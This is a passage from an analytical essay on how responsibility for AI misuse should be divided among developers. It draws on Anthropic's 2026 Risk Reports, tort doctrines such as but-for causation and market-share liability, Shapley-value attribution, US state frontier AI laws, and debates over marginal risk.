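Williams and Freund's main remaining worry is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. They suggest some easy improvements, such as requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level.

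### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all of the company's models together, so Anthropic can't make the risk look smaller by dividing it among them. For each threat, the company promises to address both marginal and absolute risk. It defines marginal risk as what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Unusually, it defines absolute risk as the risk from the whole industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

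This is close to asking what would happen if every developer made the same claim. If every developer had a model like C, the total harm would be 100 units if the models were substitutes, or 300 units if there were three developers and their harms added up. That makes the definition useful, but it doesn't give the actual total, because other developers have different models and safeguards.

In February Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from new ones as low with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test, because the risks were low and staying in business let it do useful things. This main conclusion didn't rely on the marginal argument, so by that reasoning Anthropic didn't need the extra analysis or the approval of the board and the trust.

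This makes the low ratings very important, and a reviewer should test them as hard as any comparison with a competitor. The evaluation organisation METR examined another part of the February report, on the risk from AI that automates research, with access to some non-public material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its rating of "very low". That risk isn't misuse, but the review shows that a knowledgeable outsider can disagree with a rating even after seeing more evidence than the public.

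Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August covers the period up to 15 July 2026. According to thezvi, it again discusses both absolute and marginal risk, and rates biological risk as low but not negligible. It raises one rating from "very low" in February to "low". The trust had the power to ask for an outside review of the report but hadn't done so.

Anthropic again concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test. According to thezvi's summary, its reasons included setting a good example, building strong safeguards, publishing information and supporting some safety laws. He sees merit in several of these but notes that the company can't be objective about them. The reasons also depend on a comparison with competitors, because setting a good example only helps if other companies would otherwise behave worse. So even a report that doesn't argue from marginal risk can depend on what the world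 would be like without the company.

The August report also describes ways Anthropic speeds up its competitors. They train models on Claude's answers without permission, use Claude in their own research, learn from Anthropic's findings and attract more investment because of its success. If Anthropic cited a rival's model to show that Claude adds little risk, and that model was good partly because its developer had copied Claude, Anthropic would be subtracting harm it had helped cause. A reviewer of any marginal argument should therefore ask where the rival's abilities came from.

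Neither report includes hacking among its main threats, which thezvi finds odd. Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations when it rewrote the policy in February, and Williams and Freund suggest that it may no longer expect such operations to cause a catastrophe. The reports don't rate hacking separately, even though it is the kind of misuse for which comparisons between models are most detailed.

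Ratings such as "low" are also hard to compare with a limit. For new biological weapons, though, the August report gives numbers, which thezvi discusses. Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given group makes a serious attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year, at the high end of its estimates and 1 in 20,000 per decade at the low end. Thezvi thinks even the high estimate is too low.

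Anthropic also notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars or more a year. At 0.2%, the expected damage would still be at least tens of billions. If only a tenth of that were due to AI, AI would add billions a year, more than the $1 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues used as a rough reference for catastrophic risk.

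## Deciding what each developer is responsible for

A developer may have a duty to prevent misuse, which could mean testing a model, adding safeguards or not releasing it. If an attack happens, the developer may also be liable, meaning that it has to compensate the victims.

Duty and liability depend on different facts. Whether a developer did its duty depends on what it could reasonably have expected when it released the model. Liability depends on what caused a particular attack. A careless developer may therefore never be liable, because nobody happens to misuse its model. Strict liability may also require payment for an attack even if the developer was careful.

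European lawmakers have dealt mostly with developers' duties. In *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, Noto La Diega and Bezerra complain that the EU's AI Act overshadowed a proposed liability directive on access to evidence and proof of causation. The EU abandoned that directive in early 2025, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025).

US courts often judge a duty of care by an industry's customs, but following custom isn't a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly sailed without one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't defend weak safeguards just by showing that its rivals' safeguards were equally weak.

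However, comparing costs in this way can also excuse a developer. A radio protects a tug's own cargo whatever other tugs do, but safeguards on A prevent no harm if attackers switch to C. A court that weighed the cost of A's safeguards against the harm they prevent would therefore let A's developer do without them. It would reach the opposite result if it compared the cost of safeguards on all three models with the 100 units of harm they would prevent together.

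A company that weakens its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones also takes a legal risk. Williams and colleagues point out that the company would struggle to call the harm unforeseeable, since it had already recognised the danger and acted on it.

### When any of the models would have been enough

Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks in a year, each doing one unit of harm. Any one of models A, B and C would have been enough for 60 of them, either B or C for another 30, and only C for the last 10.

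Under the but-for test, no developer is responsible for the first 90 attacks, because each would have happened even if any one model had been missing. C's developer is responsible for only the other 10. If a rival releases D, which is as strong as C, none of the four developers is responsible for any of the 100 attacks under this test.

For complements such as X and Y, the test finds that both developers caused any attack that needed both models.

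For fires that merge, US law replaces the but-for test with a rule about multiple sufficient causes. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, treats each act as a cause if it alone would have been enough to do the harm at the same time. Under this rule, which resembles the stand-alone contribution, A's developer would be a cause of 60 attacks, B's of 90 and C's of 100. The sum, 250, can exceed the number of attacks because one attack can have several causes.

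However, the rule would apply to all three developers only if the attacker had got enough help from each of their models.

Williams and colleagues offer an analogy that fits some AI cases better. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can say that the worker would have become ill without its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

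The rule for merging fires doesn't help this worker, because no single mine was enough to cause the disease. Leave-one-out and stand-alone contributions are both zero for every mine. The Shapley value gives each mine a fifth, since in a random order each has a one-in-five chance of being second and so completing a harmful pair. Some legal scholars use a test with a similar effect, under which an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the harm. Each mine meets this test, because it is a necessary part of any pair that includes it.

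Attackers who cross-check one model's answers against another's could create a similar case. If an attack needed help from any two of five models, and the attacker used all five, each developer could correctly say that the other four would have been enough.

### Who pays, and how much

After finding that several companies caused a harm, a court must still decide how much each must pay. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of them, and the company that pays can then seek contributions from the others. This protects victims when one company is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, but it moves that company's share onto the rest. If C's developer were a foreign company that no court could reach, the developers of A and B might have to pay for all 60 attacks that the three models jointly caused.

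British law on mesothelioma shows why this choice matters. In 2002, in *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, the House of Lords held employers liable for materially increasing a worker's risk of the disease, although nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused it. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the Lords limited each employer's liability to a share of the loss. Within months, Parliament restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma so that victims wouldn't bear the share of an employer that no longer existed.

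Several recent AI bills include joint and several liability, but only among companies connected to the same model, not among rival developers whose models could replace one another. Model legislation from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would apply it to the parties in the value chain of a model that caused harm. A 2026 bill in the Maryland General Assembly would apply it to a model's developer and its deployer, the company that offers the model to users. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a similar rule in a federal proposal.

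Another Future of Life Institute (2026) bill, on strict liability, comes closer to counting total harm. Its definition of catastrophic harm includes 100 or more deaths, either in one event or from all of one developer's models combined over 12 months. But if ten developers' models caused 99 deaths per developer in a year, 990 people would die without any developer reaching the threshold on deaths.

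Economists have studied the final step, in which the companies divide the bill among themselves. Ferey and Dehez propose using the Shapley value, and argue that it can justify the way American legal guidance apportions harm that people cause one after another. Suppose a careless driver does 40 units of harm to a pedestrian, and a careless surgeon then makes the injury 60 units worse. The driver caused all 100 units, because the pedestrian wouldn't have needed surgery otherwise, while the surgeon caused only 60. The Shapley value assigns the first 40 units to the driver and splits the other 60 equally, so the driver pays for 70 and the surgeon for 30.

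A court would often prefer unequal shares when one defendant behaved much worse than the other. If it thought the surgeon was twice as much at fault, it could assign 20 of the 60 units to the driver and 40 to the surgeon. The driver would then pay 60 in total and the surgeon 40. A court could likewise charge a developer that ignored warnings more than one whose safeguards narrowly failed.

### Market-share liability

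Sometimes a victim knows what kind of product did the harm but not who made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered the case of a woman who blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years she couldn't tell which one had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each company would have to pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it couldn't have made her mother's pills.

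This resembles a usage share, with sales used as a proxy for misuse. It could suit cases like the AI-built exploit that Google reported in May 2026, where Google could not identify the model.

Suppose nobody knows which model served any of the 100 attacks, and A has 50% of the market, B 30% and C 20%. A's developer can prove that A wasn't capable of 40 of the attacks, so it pays for half of the other 60, or 30. B's developer can rule out 10, so it pays for 30% of 90, or 27. C's developer can't rule out any, so it pays for 20. Together they pay for 77 attacks, and the victims get nothing for the other 23. In California, the victims can't recover the shortfall from the developers, because the state's Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that each company owes only its own share.

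| Legal rule | Attribution rule it resembles | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Multiple sufficient causes | Stand-alone | 60 | 90 | 100 | 250 |
| Joint and several liability, after Shapley contributions | Shapley share | 20 | 35 | 45 | 100 |
| Market share, with proof of innocence | Usage share | 30 | 27 | 20 | 77 |

The second and third rows assume that attackers got enough help from every model capable of giving it, and the last assumes that nobody knows which model they used.

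Market share is a much worse guide to responsibility for AI misuse than it was for DES injuries. DES pills were identical, so a company that sold a tenth of them probably caused about a tenth of the injuries. AI models differ in ability and safeguards, and attackers don't choose them in the same proportions as ordinary users. The developer of a popular, well-protected model could have to pay damages for attacks that criminals carried out with an obscure, unprotected one. Developers of open-weight models may have no sales to count.

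New York's highest court went further in a 1989 DES case, *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly*. It based liability on the risk that each company had created for the public, so a manufacturer couldn't avoid liability by proving that a victim's mother had taken another company's pills. Similar reasoning supports giving A 20 units even if no attacker ever used it.

### The baselines in California and New York law

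Lawmakers who define dangerous AI also have to decide what to compare a model with. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, which according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws mostly require developers to plan and disclose, and leave compensation for harm to ordinary liability law.

California's SB 53 covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) doesn't define material contribution. On an ordinary reading, though, a model contributes materially to an attack that relies on it even if another model would have served just as well, so a developer couldn't dismiss the risk by arguing that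 its model was replaceable.

SB 53 does exclude risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. C's developer could therefore cite a textbook or a website as an existing source, but not B. In effect, the law's baseline is today's public information without today's AI models.

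That baseline can still change. If people post dangerous answers from AI models on public websites, a later developer could argue that the information is now available from a source that isn't a model. The exclusion also covers only information, and a model that carries out a complex task for an attacker provides more than the attacker could get by reading about it.

But SB 53 covers only part of the total that A, B and C add. Its cyberattack provision applies only when a model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so it wouldn't cover a ransomware gang that directs the model. Ordinary fraud and extortion would also rarely do $1 billion of damage in one incident, although many incidents together could do far more.

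New York has changed its definition of causation twice. The drafts of its RAISE Act covered harm by an "intervening human actor", such as a terrorist who uses a model. Under the first version in the New York State Senate, from March 2025, such harm counted against a developer only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". That phrase doesn't specify a baseline, so its effect on C's developer would depend on which baseline a court chose. C makes all 100 attacks easier than they would be without AI models, but only 10 of them easier than they would be with B.

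C makes all 100 attacks easier than they would be without AI models, but only 10 of them easier than they would be with B available.

The version that became law in December 2025 was stricter about causation. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. The attacker's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and it had to be something that better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes New York's proposed standard as narrower than California's.

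Courts developed the substantial-factor test partly to deal with cases like the merging fires, so C's developer would probably have met the substantial-factor condition even with B available. But the condition about prevention could have reintroduced the but-for test. C's developer could have argued that better safeguards wouldn't have prevented an attack, because the attacker would have switched to B.

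A replacement text from the New York State Senate (2026) repealed that clause before it took effect and adopted California's language on material contribution, along with the exclusion for public information from sources other than foundation models. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

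The same rewrite removed a duty to prevent harm. The 2025 version prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. The new version requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither version lets victims sue under the Act, and under both a developer can argue that someone else was responsible.

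Illinois followed with a law that takes effect on the same day. Its definition of catastrophic risk is virtually identical to those of California and New York, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, would have waived some requirements for a model if the developer foresaw no material difference in abilities or risks from one of its own models that it had already evaluated. Risk could still have crept up a little, but small increases couldn't have built up indefinitely, because the comparison had to be with an evaluated model.

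### Comparisons in Europe and in Congress

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, lets developers compare their models with other companies' models in at least one place. Commitment 6, on security, exempts a model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. If B were open-weight, A's developer wouldn't have to protect A's weights from theft under this commitment.

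That is one of the more reasonable uses of marginal risk, because a thief who can download a better model has little reason to steal a worse one. The argument could still fail if A were better than B at one dangerous task, or if attackers gained something from having both.

The code also lets a developer skip some steps, such as certain outside evaluations, if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model that has already been through a risk assessment. The developer has to match a model that someone has found acceptable, whereas the clauses in companies' safety frameworks let it point to a rival's more dangerous model.

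In late 2026, the US Congress was considering several stronger duties. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By early December there were three other serious bills, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

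A regulator with the power to block releases would still have to choose a baseline. If it blocked only models that added significant harm beyond what was already available, risk creep could continue. One of the three bills, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That describes accidents better than misuse, in which a model does what an attacker wants.

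### Acts that are wrong as part of a set

Moral philosophers have considered the same problem outside the law. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot and kill a third at the same moment. Neither shooter made him worse off, because the other's shot alone would have killed him. If an act is wrong only when it makes someone worse off, neither did anything wrong, which Parfit thinks is absurd. He concludes that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

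Parfit limits the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that bystanders don't share the blame. For the 60 attacks that any of the models would make possible, that group is the developers of A, B and C. For the next 30 it is the developers of B and C, and for the last 10 it is C's developer alone. A's developer therefore shares responsibility for the 60, even though removing A alone would prevent none of them.

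The definition works less well for complements. Either X's developer or Y's could prevent the 80 units that need both models, so each is a smallest group on its own, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

Parfit didn't think people should decide what to do by calculating their share of a total, though. In another of his examples, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere while someone else takes your place on the platform. Your share of the miners' rescue would be 25 lives, but you should save the ten, because then 110 people live instead of 100. A regulator who banned A because of its 20-unit Shapley share would make a similar mistake if attackers used C instead.

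The two examples are consistent when judged by what the whole group should do. Neither shooter should fire, and the five rescuers should split up. The developers of A, B and C should all adopt good safeguards if the benefits outweigh the combined burdens. It is harder to say what a developer should do if it knows the others won't. A shooter gives up nothing worthwhile by not firing, but a developer who withholds a model deprives its honest users of it. Parfit's example shows that "someone else would have done it" isn't a complete excuse, but it doesn't show how much a company must sacrifice when doing so would help nobody.

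### Degrees of responsibility

Computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern turned this kind of reasoning into a number in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). To find how responsible an act is for an outcome, they count the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If that number is k:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

If n identical causes would each have been enough to produce the outcome, the other n − 1 would have to be removed before any one of them made a difference, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/n. A cause that makes a difference even with all the others present has a degree of 1, and something that didn't cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

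For an attack in which each of the three models gave the attacker enough help, A, B and C each have a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Multiplying each model's degree by the number of attacks of each type and adding the results gives A 20 units, B 35 and C 45, the same as their Shapley shares. But the two methods agree only because these models are pure substitutes.

In Chockler and Halpern's election example, a candidate wins 11–0. Five other votes would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, and the degrees add up to 11/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, and the degrees add up to 6. For the worker with five asbestos exposures, three other mines would have to provide protection before any one mine made the difference, so each mine has a degree of 1/4, and the five add up to 1.25.

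A court couldn't use these degrees directly to divide compensation, since the mines would together pay 125% of the loss. For models X and Y, the 80 units that need both models would count in full against each developer. The degrees measure how close each party came to being decisive, so they need not add up to 1.

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which also depends on what people knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10, the responsibility each could have expected on average. Similarly, A's developer has no responsibility for an attack that used only C, but it may have had some blame when it released a model that attackers might well have chosen. Blame is therefore more useful for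 defining a duty to prevent harm, and responsibility for assigning liability.

### The dispute over marginal risk

In 2026, AI researcher David Krueger made a broader moral case against judging developers by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add. He was writing about the danger that AI will kill everyone, not about misuse. His example is a biology laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. In his view, this wouldn't be acceptable even if another laboratory were just as careless. He also argues that developers should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks, and that using marginal risk as a standard makes this harder.

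The example is weaker than it looks, because the two laboratories' risks nearly add up. Together they have a 1.99% chance of starting at least one pandemic in a month, so the second laboratory adds almost a percentage point, and someone who cared only about marginal risk would also close it. The case is harder when a careless laboratory adds almost nothing, as A does when C is available.

One commenter imagines three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of making it safe enough if they do. The first to build it determines the outcome. The chance of disaster is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%. With two developers it is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points, although any one of them alone would create a 72% chance.

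Krueger estimated that one developer's marginal risk was a third to a tenth of the total. He accepted that this estimate was too simple, but replied that it is more accurate when the risks are smaller, which is correct if they are also independent. If each developer had a 1% chance of building such an AI instead of 80%, the third developer would add about a third of the total risk.

The commenter agreed that it was a terrible scenario and that the calculation doesn't account for coordination. The 2.88-point figure applies if one developer quits while the others continue. If all three quit, the whole 89.28% disappears.

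Developers also have different incentives when the risk is extinction than when it is misuse. Krueger notes that a company facing an 80% chance of killing everyone, itself included, would have a reason to stop if it trusted the others to stop too. Harm from ransomware falls mostly on other people, so a developer may want to continue even if all its rivals have stopped.

Another commenter objected that AI developers' real justification for their work is their belief that their involvement improves the odds of a good future, not that they add little risk. Krueger replied that he was criticising marginal risk as an accepted standard, whatever individuals believe.

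The opposing view is that only added risk can justify a restriction. Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, argues that governments have decades of policy for computer systems and should depart from it only once they understand what AI adds. Otherwise, he warns, they will waste effort on ineffective rules and lose the benefits of the technology. Casado writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. As an example, he says that many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but that much stronger models had since had minimal effects on threats.

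That evidence is two years old and predates the AI-built exploit that Google found, but the principle doesn't depend on that evidence. If withdrawing A would prevent no attacks, ordering its withdrawal would only hurt its legitimate users, even if A's share of the harm were set at 20 units.

Casado's argument also doesn't support comparing a model with its competitors. He wants to measure AI against existing computer systems, and on that baseline A, B and C together add 100 units. Someone who accepts his principle could oppose a ban on A alone and still support a rule requiring safeguards on all three.
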